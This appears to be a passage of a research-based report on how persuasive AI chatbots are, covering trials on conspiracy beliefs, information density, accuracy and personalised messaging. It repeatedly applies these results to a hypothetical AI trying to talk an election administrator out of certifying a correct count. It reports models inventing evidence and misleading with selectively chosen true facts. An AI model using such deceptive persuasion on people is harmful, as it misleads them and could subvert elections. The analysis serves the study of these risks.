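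Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and only those who rated it between 25 and 75 continued. Software then randomly assigned the AI to argue that the theory was true or false. Starting with undecided people makes the comparison fair, because committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, the second used the standard version, and the third added an instruction to use only accurate arguments. The fourth used four newer models with their normal safeguards. The instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

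The table shows the average change in belief for the versions that argued both sides, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

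These figures compare belief before and after the conversation, without a control group, because earlier trials had found almost no change in people who discussed something unrelated. With either version of GPT-4o that could lie, the increases and decreases in belief did not differ significantly in size. Participants in those experiments also rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it was promoting the conspiracy theory. The results show no sign that people can tell when a fluent argument is misleading them.

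The table omits the fourth newer model, GPT-5.2, because it mostly refused to promote the conspiracy theory it was assigned. It argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points. Such refusals protect people only from someone who has no other model to use.

The instruction to be accurate cut the effect of promoting a theory by about two thirds and left the effect of debunking almost unchanged. In some conversations, the model tried to defend the theory with true facts but ended up arguing against it. Even when it did defend the theory, its effect was only 64 percent of the standard model's. Some effect remained because an AI can choose true facts that suggest a false conclusion and leave out the context. An official who checks each claim separately would not catch this.

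Afterwards, everyone whose AI had promoted a theory learned that the AI had probably given them false information, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below its starting level. A false belief that an AI has just created is evidently not hard to remove. However, the correction came within minutes, from a model that had read the whole conversation. A deputy could do the same only if the administrator told him what she had been reading.

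The correction was ethically necessary, but it prevented anyone from measuring how long the raised belief would otherwise have lasted. The two-month result from 2024 concerns beliefs that an AI had weakened with accurate evidence, so it does not show that false doubts last as long.

In the first experiment, 16 percent of participants moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against a conspiracy theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for one. Costello and colleagues see this as a possible advantage for truth. But some of the gap may come from the scale, because the average participant started at 55 and so could fall by 55 points but rise by only 45.

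In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After the AI argued against a theory, the proportion who would publicly post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for one, private belief rose by more than 20 points, but the proportion who would post in its favour rose by less than 9, which could be due to chance. People seem to want better grounds for endorsing a claim publicly than for believing it privately. The posts were hypothetical, but refusing to certify an election is far more public and riskier than posting about one.

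### From conspiracy theories to a certified count

The 2024 trial is good evidence that an AI can shift more than weak opinions. Belief in fraud in the 2020 election fell by 10.6 points relative to the control group. Among participants who called their theory extremely important to how they saw the world, belief in it fell by only 5.8 points, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 11.4. Since even their belief fell, an official's confidence does not guarantee that a conversation will have no effect.

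The believers lacked good grounds for their beliefs. When Costello and colleagues checked the theories in their 2026 experiments, 91 percent were false. Someone can be 95 percent sure of a false theory because they have seen a persuasive video and never heard the explanation for what it shows. An AI that supplies the explanation removes most of the support for the belief. An election administrator may also be 95 percent sure that a count is right, but she has compared the totals with the number of ballots issued. She isn't missing a fact that would show the count was wrong, so an AI would have to invent one or make the true facts look suspicious.

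Participants could also give up their beliefs with little consequence. The most common subject in the 2024 trial was the assassination of John F. Kennedy, and people can change their minds about that privately without doing anything differently. Ballot and colleagues chose COVID-19 partly because people resist persuasion more when the subject affects them personally. Their AI-labelled chatbot had a smaller effect than GPT-4 Turbo did in 2024, which fits that explanation, although the studies differ in other ways. Even so, nobody who gave up a theory about COVID-19 faced legal action or lost a job for doing so, whereas the administrator would have to break the law to act on the AI's argument if she accepted it.

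The experiments that raised belief match her situation better in one respect, because the AI was usually promoting something false. But they excluded everyone whose belief started below 25, and she might put the chance of a wrong count at 2 percent. Adding GPT-4o's 12 points to her 2 would assume she started out undecided. Costello and colleagues leave whether an AI can sow doubt in sceptics to future work. Because she can check claims against her own records, the 4.6 points from the version limited to accurate arguments is probably a better starting guess than the larger figures, though it also comes from people who had no records to consult.

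An official who had not supervised the count would be more like the participants in these experiments. Suppose the administrator resigned and, two days before the deadline, the county appointed a replacement who had heard rumours about the voting machines and was unsure whether to believe them. He could easily rate the chance of a serious error at 40 percent, well within the range that Costello and colleagues studied. He would also have no memory of the count to check an AI's claims against, though he could ask the staff who had done it.

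## Whether dense evidence or psychological tactics do the persuading

The AI that talked people out of conspiracy theories gave them facts, but it was also polite, patient and quick, and it responded to whatever they had just written. Any of these could have persuaded them. Officials can look up facts, but that won't protect them from charm. The most useful evidence comes from experiments that try to change one part of the AI's behaviour at a time.

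### Bigger models, extra training and conversation

In the UK trials of 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model, its training and its instructions. They measured a model's size by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The largest models had more than 10,000 times the compute of the smallest. Across all of them, the effect on opinion rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of compute:

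effect in points ≈ constant + 1.59 × log₁₀(compute)

Ten times the compute adds about 1.6 points (95 percent interval, 1.1 to 2.1), and a hundred times adds about 3.2. The pattern was clear among open models that the researchers had trained for chat in the same way. Among commercial models, the estimate for a tenfold increase was 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9, so size may not have mattered there. Companies finish their models in different and undisclosed ways. OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.6 points and its March 2025 version by 11.8, although the two were probably the same size. The difference is about equal to the gain from a hundredfold increase in compute on the fitted line.

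The researchers also tried two kinds of post-training for persuasion. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added 0.3 points, which could be due to chance. Having a second model pick the best of several draft replies added 2.3 points to an average of 7.3 for open models, and the smallest of these had a relative gain of 51 percent. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on an average of 9.8, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much. Giving a model personal information about the participant added less than half a point.

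Conversation made a bigger difference. Some participants only read a 200-word persuasive message, which moved their opinion by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and by 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same models moved opinion by 2.9 and 3.6 points more than the messages did. A letter from an AI would therefore have well over half the effect of a chat with it, at least on people who read the letter to the end.

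### Eight ways to argue

Most of the eight randomly assigned instructions came from research on how people persuade each other. The table gives each one's average effect across the trials, relative to the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible, which moved opinion by 8.3 points. The last column comes from one trial in which GPT-4o talked to about 25,600 people.

| Instruction | What the model had to do | Effect relative to the bare instruction (points) | Checkable claims per conversation |
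|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with facts, data and studies the person is unlikely to know | +2.3 | 8.0 |
| Free choice | Mix any of the other strategies as it sees fit | +1.4 | 3.4 |
| Debate | Pile up different kinds of argument and rebut every objection | +1.3 | 3.9 |
| Social norms | Show that similar or respected people already agree | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Storytelling | Tell a moving story about one person and draw a lesson from it | 0.0 | 2.2 |
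| Bare instruction | Be as persuasive as possible | (reference) | 1.6 |
| Moral reframing | Find out what the person values and present the position as serving those values | −0.8 | 1.0 |
| Deep canvassing | Ask open questions and listen, and argue only after understanding the person's view | −1.5 | 0.9 |

Moral reframing might mean presenting a climate policy to a patriotic listener as a way to protect the countryside. Deep canvassing began as a doorstep method in which campaigners have long, non-judgemental conversations with voters. Both have had some success when people use them, so it is surprising that they did worse than no strategy.

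The setting may partly explain this. A model that spends the first few of about seven exchanges asking questions has little time left to argue. The storytelling instruction told the model to describe someone it had recently spoken to online. It had spoken to no such person, and a chatbot's made-up anecdote may not move people as a neighbour's true story would. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude only that the psychological strategies were weaker as these models used them, and leave open how well they work in general. The models seemed to follow their instructions. When GPT-4o graded 1,000 conversations, it always found more of the assigned strategy than of any other, although no human checked the grades.

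The ranking also changed somewhat between trials. In the first, where most conversations were with open models, the debate instruction outperformed the bare one by 2.0 points, while the information instruction did so by only 1.4. Weaker models may lack the information needed to benefit from an instruction to provide facts.

Deep canvassing was the least persuasive approach tested. GPT-4o made less than one checkable claim per conversation when it used this approach, but it still moved opinion by nearly 7 points on average. Instructing the AI to provide facts made it more persuasive, but it could persuade people without that instruction.

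### Counting claims

Information density is the number of checkable factual claims the AI makes in a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues measured it by having GPT-4o list the checkable claims in every message, leaving out common knowledge. A statement that rents in Manchester rose by a certain percentage last year would count, but a complaint that housing is too expensive would not. GPT-4o found 466,769 claims in about 669,000 messages. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in a sample of 198 messages, and their average count correlated strongly with GPT-4o's (0.87).

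Instructions that led models to make more claims also made them more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The correlation across instructions was 0.77, but the interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99 because there were only eight instructions. The information instruction increased both persuasion and the number of claims most in the newest models. The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with that instruction and fewer than 10 without it.

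The researchers then compared every combination of model, training and instruction in the trials. They estimate that information density explains 44 percent of the differences in persuasion between these combinations, and 75 percent among commercial models. These percentages describe why some versions of the AI persuaded more than others, not how much of the total persuasion came from facts. They don't explain the 7 points that even the worst instruction achieved, some of which probably came from reasons and opinions that the count leaves out.

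It also doesn't prove that the extra claims caused the extra persuasion. Software assigned the instructions at random, so the instructions caused the differences in persuasion. But an instruction to provide facts also changes a message's length, its tone, how confident it sounds and how directly it addresses the issue. Any of these changes might be what persuades people, even if the number of claims rises at the same time.

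Grok-3, tested in the same trials, fits the theory badly. Under the seven instructions other than the information instruction, it made about 10 more claims per conversation than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. At 0.3 points per claim, it should have been 3 points more persuasive, but the difference was 0.5 points and could be chance. With the information instruction, it made about 24 more claims, which should have added 7 points, but its lead was about 1.4 points, which could also be chance. Participants did not feel they had learned significantly more from it either. People may stop absorbing claims at some point, or Grok-3's claims may have been worse, since the share that were accurate was about 40 percentage points lower than GPT-4o's under the information instruction.

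### Taking the facts away

Forbidding the model from using facts is a better way to test whether facts cause persuasion. Costello, Pennycook and Rand did this in *Just the facts*, where they gave each of 1,290 conspiracy believers one of eight versions of the dialogue with GPT-4. In the standard version, which closely followed the 2024 trial, belief fell by 10.9 points on the 100-point scale. In another version, the model had to say that the theory was false and persuade the person without using evidence, counterarguments or reasoning, and belief fell by only 3.8 points.

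In the second version, the model mostly acknowledged the feelings behind the belief, told stories about false beliefs, and asked people to think of those the events had hurt, such as the victims and first responders of the September 11 attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Even the 3.8 points may overstate its effect, because this experiment had no comparison group that discussed an unrelated topic. In a second experiment that included one, belief in that group fell by 1.4 points without any argument.

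The researchers also told the model to inform people without trying to change their minds. Its replies became much less chatty and sympathetic, but belief still fell by 11.6 points, slightly more than with the standard version. Presenting the conversation as a debate made no clear difference, and neither did warning participants that the AI would try to persuade them.

These comparisons support the view that facts persuade more than rapport, but they are coarse. Each could reliably detect only a difference of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect, so the experiment would probably have missed a 3-point effect of friendliness. The ban on facts also removed sources and reasoning and replaced them with stories and emotional appeals. The result therefore shows that evidence and argument matter together, but not how much the individual facts contribute. *Just the facts*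 also cites an experiment by Lin and colleagues on the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, in which an AI canvasser became much less persuasive without factual claims, so the result is not limited to conspiracy theories.

Making fewer claims did not measurably weaken persuasion in one version, where the model had to keep its replies as short as possible. It wrote about half as many words as the standard version and made 17.7 claims instead of 26.2. Belief still fell by 13.8 points. If each claim changed belief by 0.3 points, as in the UK trials, the short version would have reduced belief by about 2.6 points less than the standard version. The interval for the actual difference runs from 1.5 points worse to 6.9 points better, which excludes a shortfall that large. The subjects and models differ between the two studies, but this is some evidence that the first claims persuade more than later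 ones.

The second experiment used GPT-5.2, a newer model, with 903 believers. Some had the usual conversation, and others received a single message that answered what they had written about their theory. Compared with the unrelated chat, the conversation reduced belief by 13.1 points and the message by 10.3. Conversation thus added 2.8 points (interval from about zero to 5.7), close to the 2.9 and 3.6 points it added in the UK trials. Much of what looks like conversational skill may come from giving the AI the person's views before it writes. Relevance seems to matter, because Costello and colleagues found that a dialogue about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump reduced belief in conspiracy theories more than a fixed fact sheet did.

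### Slowing the AI down

The 2026 comparison with debaters and canvassers tested the same idea in a different way. The AI systems had strategies and information available to any well-prepared debater, but they wrote far faster. Championship debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to replies about as long as the debaters' and made it wait about a minute and a half before sending each one.

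With the AI slowed down, the average number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the effect on opinion fell by 4.2 points. The slowed-down AI did exactly as well as debaters who had spent eight hours practising with a coaching tool, while the unrestricted AI beat those debaters by 4.1 points. Participants also rated the slowed-down AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat fell about half as much.

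Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 percent of the differences in persuasion, though 13 averages are not many. This fit used a scale where each doubling of claims counts equally, which implies diminishing returns from each additional claim. Going from 12 claims to 37 gained 4.2 points, or 0.17 per claim, a little over half the rate in the 2025 trials.

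But the restriction changed several things at once. A shorter message has less room for explanation as well as for facts, and a long pause gives the reader time to think of objections. The coached debaters' results are also hard to explain by the number of claims alone. Coaching raised their claims by 54 percent, from about 3 per conversation to about 4.6, without a clear gain in persuasion. They then tied with an AI that made about 12. The debaters seem to have been more persuasive per claim than the AI, so skill in choosing and presenting facts may also matter.

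Newer models appear to supply more facts even without further training for persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused the persuasion instruction and 60 of the stances from the UK trials in an experiment. Its chatbot made 2.0 checkable claims per message, compared with an average of 0.7 in the earlier work. The newer model is the most obvious reason, although the experiment did not compare models directly. The main finding was that disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. The warning in *Just the facts* had no detectable effect, but that study could have missed a moderate one.

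### Persuasion and accuracy

The models that supplied the most facts also got more of them wrong. In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 percent of claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for accuracy.

The information instruction lowered the share of accurate claims for the most persuasive models. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, the share fell from 78 percent with the other instructions to 62 percent. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70 to 56 percent in one trial and from 82 to 72 percent in another. The training that made open models more persuasive also made them slightly less accurate. A plausible reason is that a model instructed to keep producing facts runs out of those it can recall reliably and starts to guess.

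Training open models to imitate successful conversations increased the share of accurate claims by about 5 points and had almost no effect on persuasion. But someone who cares only about persuading people would choose a different method. The researchers used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations in which the combination of AI model, training and instruction looked most persuasive. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. The AI made 22.5 claims per conversation and 30 percent of them were inaccurate, so a participant read about seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

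The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims, and may have done little to persuade people themselves. To test this, the researchers told a large open model, Llama 3.1 405B, that it could make up evidence whenever a lie would be more persuasive than the truth. It was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary information instruction, and if anything slightly less. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test provides little evidence about how well lying works. Comparing versions of the AI that made the same number of claims provides better evidence. Versions with more false claims were not clearly more persuasive in any of the trials, and were less persuasive in two.

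This probably depends on the issue. Most of the UK stances concerned policies on which reasonable people disagree, so the AI could make an honest case for either side. A conspiracy theory usually has no honest case, and limiting GPT-4o to accurate arguments cut its success in promoting one by about two thirds. An AI arguing about rail investment gains little from being able to lie, but one trying to convince the election administrator that her sound count was wrong would gain much more.

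### Good evidence or the appearance of it

Participants were poor at telling true claims from false ones. In the 2026 comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with participants' sense that it had lied to them (0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion and with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

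So people respond to what looks like evidence, but that doesn't mean they are indifferent to the truth. Someone who believes a false statistic about rents has a good reason to change their mind about housing policy. An AI that makes 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation produces one about every 23 seconds, and few people doing a paid survey would stop to look them up. Some results suggest that the quality of evidence matters when people can judge it. In the 2024 conspiracy trial, GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief less when a theory was more plausible. A new analysis of that trial in *Just the facts* found that people who said they revise their beliefs in the light of evidence changed their beliefs more than others did, although they answered those questions only after the conversation.

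Across three of the conspiracy experiments, the effect also grew with trust in AI, by about 2 points for each step up a seven-point scale. People with fairly low trust still moved by almost 11 points, so deference to AI explains at most a small part of the effect.

The 2026 data don't show why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little weight, as evidence in a trial does. If so, the administrator could protect herself by checking what she can. Suppose an AI gives her 22 claims, of which 30 percent are false, and she looks up five at random. She has about an 83 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of catching at least one false claim. One clear falsehood about her own county might make her stop trusting the rest.

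A longer list may instead persuade because it is more likely to contain the one argument that works on a particular person. Her knowledge would still help, because she would recognize many of the arguments and know the answers. But the AI needs to find only one thing she can't explain. A claim about a software fault in the voting machines would work better than one about the ballot totals, which her staff have already checked.

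A third possibility is that people don't weigh each claim but take a long list as a sign of a strong case. If so, an official could ask the AI for its single best reason and spend her time examining it. Nobody appears to have tested whether this works. The short version of the conspiracy dialogue was at least as persuasive as the standard one, so ending the conversation early might protect her less than she expects.

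There is some evidence that knowledge helps people resist persuasion. In the 2026 comparison, participants who knew less about the issue moved 7.0 points further with AI than with human persuaders, while the gap for those who knew more was 5.4 points. These figures measure only the AI's advantage over human persuaders, and an informed member of the public knows far less about housing policy than an administrator knows about her own count. The result gives some reason to expect smaller effects on her, but it can't be used to calculate them.

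Fact-checking helps less against an AI that misleads with true statements, as GPT-4o sometimes did when it was limited to accurate arguments. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), chatbots promoting sponsored books to shoppers praised those books almost every time and often connected them to the shopper's interests. They attached warnings to competing books or described them without enthusiasm. Outright fabrication was only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for others, and a shopper who checked every statement would have found little wrong.

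An AI could treat a vote count the same way. It might tell the administrator that a scanner jammed in one precinct, a memory card arrived two hours late, and a poll worker filed a complaint. Each claim could be true but have an innocent explanation in her staff's records that the AI leaves out. Checking the claims would only confirm them. She would need to ask what happened next, which she could find out more easily than almost anyone else. A state official given the same list but no access to those records would have more trouble.

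If people really do respond to good evidence, then being open to persuasion isn't always a weakness. If the count contained a real error, an AI that pointed it out would help the administrator. An official who had trained herself to ignore every argument from a machine would miss the error.

### Tactics nobody has compared

These trials compared evidence with a few respectable tactics that campaigners use openly, in a single conversation between strangers, so they do not show that evidence beats manipulation. The 2025 conversations were limited to ten exchanges. None of the eight instructions comes close to what a model could do if it talked to the same official every day for six months. It could become useful to her, remember her worries and earn her trust before mentioning the election.

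None of them told the model to flatter people either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) sorts the tactics in 3,563 persuasive conversations into arguments about content, social tactics such as flattery, and deception. The persuaders very often acknowledged the other person's point of view, but asked about their personal life in only 8 percent of cases. Because nobody assigned flattery at random, these figures on what persuaders chose to do can't measure how well it works. The friendly tone that *Just the facts* found unnecessary is also quite different from telling an official, over weeks, that only she has the courage to see what is happening.

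Threats and material inducements are missing for the simpler reason that researchers can't ethically threaten or bribe their participants. The quiz in which Claude steered people towards wrong answers did involve money, but it rewarded quiz takers for being right, and the persuader had nothing to offer them. A real persuader might promise the administrator a better job or hint that her address will appear online. Either would change the consequences of signing or refusing without giving her any evidence about the count, so it could work even if her belief stayed the same.

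The administrator's existing incentives may also limit how far facts can persuade her. Oktar, a researcher interviewed by Nautilus, argues that some beliefs tie people to their families, religions or political groups, and that we shouldn't expect information alone to change those beliefs much. The conspiracy experiments only partly support this. Among people who said that most of those close to them shared their theory, the standard dialogue in *Just the facts* still reduced belief by 7.3 points relative to the control group. But those people could change a rating on a private survey without telling their friends, while the administrator's colleagues would find out as soon as she missed the deadline. A persuader who understood this might use facts mainly to give her a respectable excuse for something that a threat had already made her want to do.

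## How much personal data add to persuasion

Most trials of political persuasion have found that messages tailored to their recipients work only slightly better than a single good message, or no better. A persuader has to know something about a person to choose a threat, a bribe or a compliment, and many people assume the same is true of arguments. *Online Political Microtargeting* (2025) describes microtargeting as aiming carefully worded messages at narrow groups of voters, using data on their demographics and habits. The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target advertisements in the 2016 US presidential election, and journalists have worried about the practice ever since. A language model makes microtargeting inexpensive because it can write a different message for every recipient.

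### What the data decide

A persuader can use personal data to decide whom to address, which issue to raise, which argument to make and what style to write in. Finding that data help with one of these decisions is weak evidence that they help with the others.

Choosing whom to address can help even if everyone gets the same message. *Machine learning reveals how personalized climate communication can both succeed and backfire* (2021) reanalysed an experiment in which targeted ads had raised Republicans' belief in climate change by 7 percentage points on average. A statistical model using 11 facts about each participant could reliably predict whose belief would rise most and whose would fall most. Party, ethnicity and age were the most useful. A campaign could use such predictions to avoid showing its ad to people it would repel.

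A party that chooses the issue to suit the voter might, for example, talk to parents about family aid and to students about student benefits. Kalla and Broockman's meta-analysis found an average effect of campaign contact near zero, but *On or off topic?* notes that they did find positive effects when campaigns targeted their messages.

Someone who wants the election administrator to delay certification has less freedom than a campaign. A party can drop taxes and talk about schools, but this persuader needs one particular decision and must eventually raise certification. If her county alone will settle the election, the persuader can't choose whom to address either. The persuader can still adapt the argument and the style, which are also what most of the AI trials test.

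### Matching a message to a personality

The best-known evidence that personal data add to persuasion comes from a field experiment that Matz and colleagues published in 2017. They wrote ads for people with particular personality traits and guessed who had those traits from their online behaviour. People were more likely to click on ads that matched their guessed personality, according to *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024). *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* reports that the experiment involved over 3.5 million people. But clicking on an ad is a small act, and it shows interest in a product more than a change of belief.

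In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, both now several generations old, to write personalized messages. Across seven studies with 1,788 participants, they tested, for example, whether extraverts preferred an iPhone ad written for extraverts. Of the 33 effects, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Openness and extraversion gave the most consistent results, while ads matched to agreeableness had no clear advantage.

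Most of these comparisons can't separate the benefit of a good match from the harm of a bad one. An introvert may dislike an ad about parties, which makes an ad written for introverts look effective even if a generic one would have done as well. Only the last study compared personalized ads with generic ones. Its 297 participants had completed a personality questionnaire six to nine months earlier, and ChatGPT wrote each of them an ad for a weekend in Rome, aimed at their most extreme trait. People who saw this ad first were willing to pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a generic ad, on a scale that went up to $2,000. The 95 percent interval runs from just above zero to about $230. The same method had no clear effect for Nike sneakers.

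Matching seems to affect how much people like a message more than what they do about it. In the one preregistered study of the seven, each participant saw a single message per topic. Those who saw a matching message rated it as more effective, but the study didn't clearly show that they were willing to pay or donate more. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also relied on ratings. In its two studies, of 440 and 804 people, participants rated real political ads as more persuasive when the ads suited their level of openness. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) summarizes other recent work as finding that changing a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality in conversations about charity changed trust and empathy but didn't consistently change donations.

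The gains also depend on the topic. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* tested messages about smartwatches and flu vaccines. In its first study, matching messages to personality worked only for vaccine messages written for conscientious people. Perhaps conscientious people have a distinctive reason to get vaccinated but not to want a smartwatch.

Where matching works, telling people about it offers little protection. Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the ads to suit different personalities, and this made no significant difference. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested pop-up warnings on personality-matched political ads in three studies, and the matched ads kept an advantage (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*).

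Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, had participants read six short posts asking for donations to cancer charities and let them donate some or all of a ten-cent bonus. GPT-4.5 and human writers wrote generic posts and posts tailored to 24 groups defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. In the first experiment, with 658 people, posts written for a group the reader didn't belong to did worse. In the second, with 642, personalized posts had an advantage. Participants were giving up real money, but persuading someone to donate a few cents is far easier than persuading them to break the law.

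### Trials on political opinions

An experiment by Tappin and colleagues (2023) is the strongest evidence that microtargeting can change political opinions. They tested messages on one set of people and used machine learning to find which message worked best for which kind of person. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* reports that messages selected this way were up to 70 percent more persuasive than the best single message for everyone. If the best single message moved opinion by 3 points, for example, a message 70 percent more persuasive would move it by about 5. The advantage appeared on some issues but not others.

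Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, let GPT-4 choose how to tailor messages to readers. They asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, including age, religion, occupation and party. Most then read a 200-word message on one of four issues. Some messages used between one and nine of the reader's facts, some used false ones, and some were generic. They instructed GPT-4 to adapt its arguments, tone and style without mentioning the facts. The table shows how far each kind of message moved opinion compared with no message, in percentage points.

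| Issue | Correct facts | Generic message | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

The generic message did significantly better than the tailored one on China and NATO, but the average difference between them could be due to chance. Each extra fact added 0.13 points, which could also be due to chance. Tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 or over more than younger people, which might matter for officials, but age was the only one of six traits to show a significant difference.

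Using false facts about the recipient halved a message's average effect compared with using no personal facts. So a persuader who guesses wrongly about an official may do worse than one who knows nothing about her, at least in a letter. In a conversation, the AI could detect the mistake and stop using the false fact.

Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations for the lack of a gain. The best case for a policy may be much the same for everyone. GPT-4 may have misrepresented what particular groups believe. Or its messages may have reflected a group's typical view accurately but addressed a stereotype, which would put off anyone who didn't fit. The last two explanations would help explain why the results differ from those of Tappin and colleagues, who measured what worked on each group instead of relying on a model's predictions.

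*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result in two trials, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on school education with 1,819. GPT-4 wrote either a generic message or one tailored to a dozen or so facts about the reader, such as marital status and home city. All the persuasive approaches moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, except one type of interview on immigration, and the tailored message did no better than the generic one. Only about 310 people read each kind of message, so the trials could have missed a difference of about a point.

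Argyle and colleagues also compared the messages and found that the tailored and generic versions differed in wording, but their central arguments largely overlapped. GPT-4 had a detailed profile and mostly used it to change how the arguments were presented. The trial is therefore good evidence that this sort of rewording adds little, but much weaker evidence about the effect of finding a different argument for each person.

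The 2025 UK trials were large enough to detect a small gain from personal data in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues used the data in three ways. In the first, the model's instructions included the participant's initial rating and written explanation. In the second, the researchers trained models on conversations accompanied by this information and nine other facts, such as party, political knowledge and how important the issue was to the person. In the third, a second model used the same information to choose among draft replies. On average, personalization added 0.43 points (95 percent interval, 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any trial. A typical conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, so personalization increased the effect by about 5 percent.

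This is the best estimate for the kind of data the researchers used, and it is far more precise than the estimate from the GPT-4 debate trial.

Teeny and Matz argued that the personal data in the 2024 experiment were too thin, since ten simple demographic facts could not be expected to do what rich psychological information does. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, answered that party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes, and that real campaigns can obtain these facts but not psychological profiles. They agreed that personalization might need richer data to give an advantage. Their point about availability is weaker for officials, because someone who wants one administrator's signature can spend weeks researching that person, which a campaign can't do for each of a million voters.

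### The arithmetic of choosing an argument

A simple calculation shows how much better data could help. Suppose an AI has five arguments that are equally persuasive on average. For any one person, each argument does somewhat better or worse than its average, and these differences have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of s points. A profile predicts the differences with correlation r, where 0 means it is useless and 1 means it is perfect. The AI uses whichever argument has the highest predicted effect. Compared with picking one argument for everybody,

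expected gain ≈ 1.16 × r × s

The highest of five independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, which is where the 1.16 comes from. Here the AI picks the highest of its five predictions. Sensible predictions vary less than the real effects do, because a forecaster with poor information should stay close to the average. Their standard deviation is r × s, so the highest of the five is on average 1.16 × r × s above the mean. If the predictions are unbiased, the real effect of that choice is on average equally far above the mean.

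The table gives the gain in percentage points for some invented values.

| Spread between people (s) | Weak profile (r = 0.2) | Good profile (r = 0.6) | Perfect profile (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 2 points | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 5 points | 1.2 | 3.5 | 5.8 |

With a spread of 2 points, even perfect knowledge of the person adds only 2.3 points, much less than the total effect of a typical conversation in the UK trials. Nobody has measured the spread, s, for arguments put to officials. *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* reports that people tend to differ little in how they respond to messages, which suggests a value near the top of the table. A spread of 2 points and a correlation just under 0.2 would fit the UK result of 0.43 points, but so would many other pairs of values. The models in those trials were also not choosing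 from a set of five arguments.

Having more arguments to choose from brings diminishing returns. The multiplier rises from 1.16 with five arguments to 1.54 with ten, and only to 2.51 with a hundred. Better information about each person can matter more. *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* modelled which message would get each consumer to choose efficient light bulbs. Compared with sending everyone the best single message, targeting improved a measure of energy use by 0.01 with ten facts about each person and by 0.04 with twenty.

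The formula assumes that the five arguments have equal averages. If one instead beats the other four by 2 points on average, with s still at 2, the AI should use that argument on nearly everyone. A good profile would then add about 0.3 points over this policy instead of 1.4, and a weak one would add almost nothing. The instruction to lead with facts was the best of eight in the UK trials, so an AI without personal data already has a strong default.

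It also assumes that a person's responses to the five arguments are independent. But someone who is easy to persuade with one argument is probably easier to persuade with the others, and knowing that a person is easy to persuade doesn't help the AI choose between arguments. If the responses had a correlation of 0.75, the gain would be half as large, assuming the profile predicted the remaining differences equally well.

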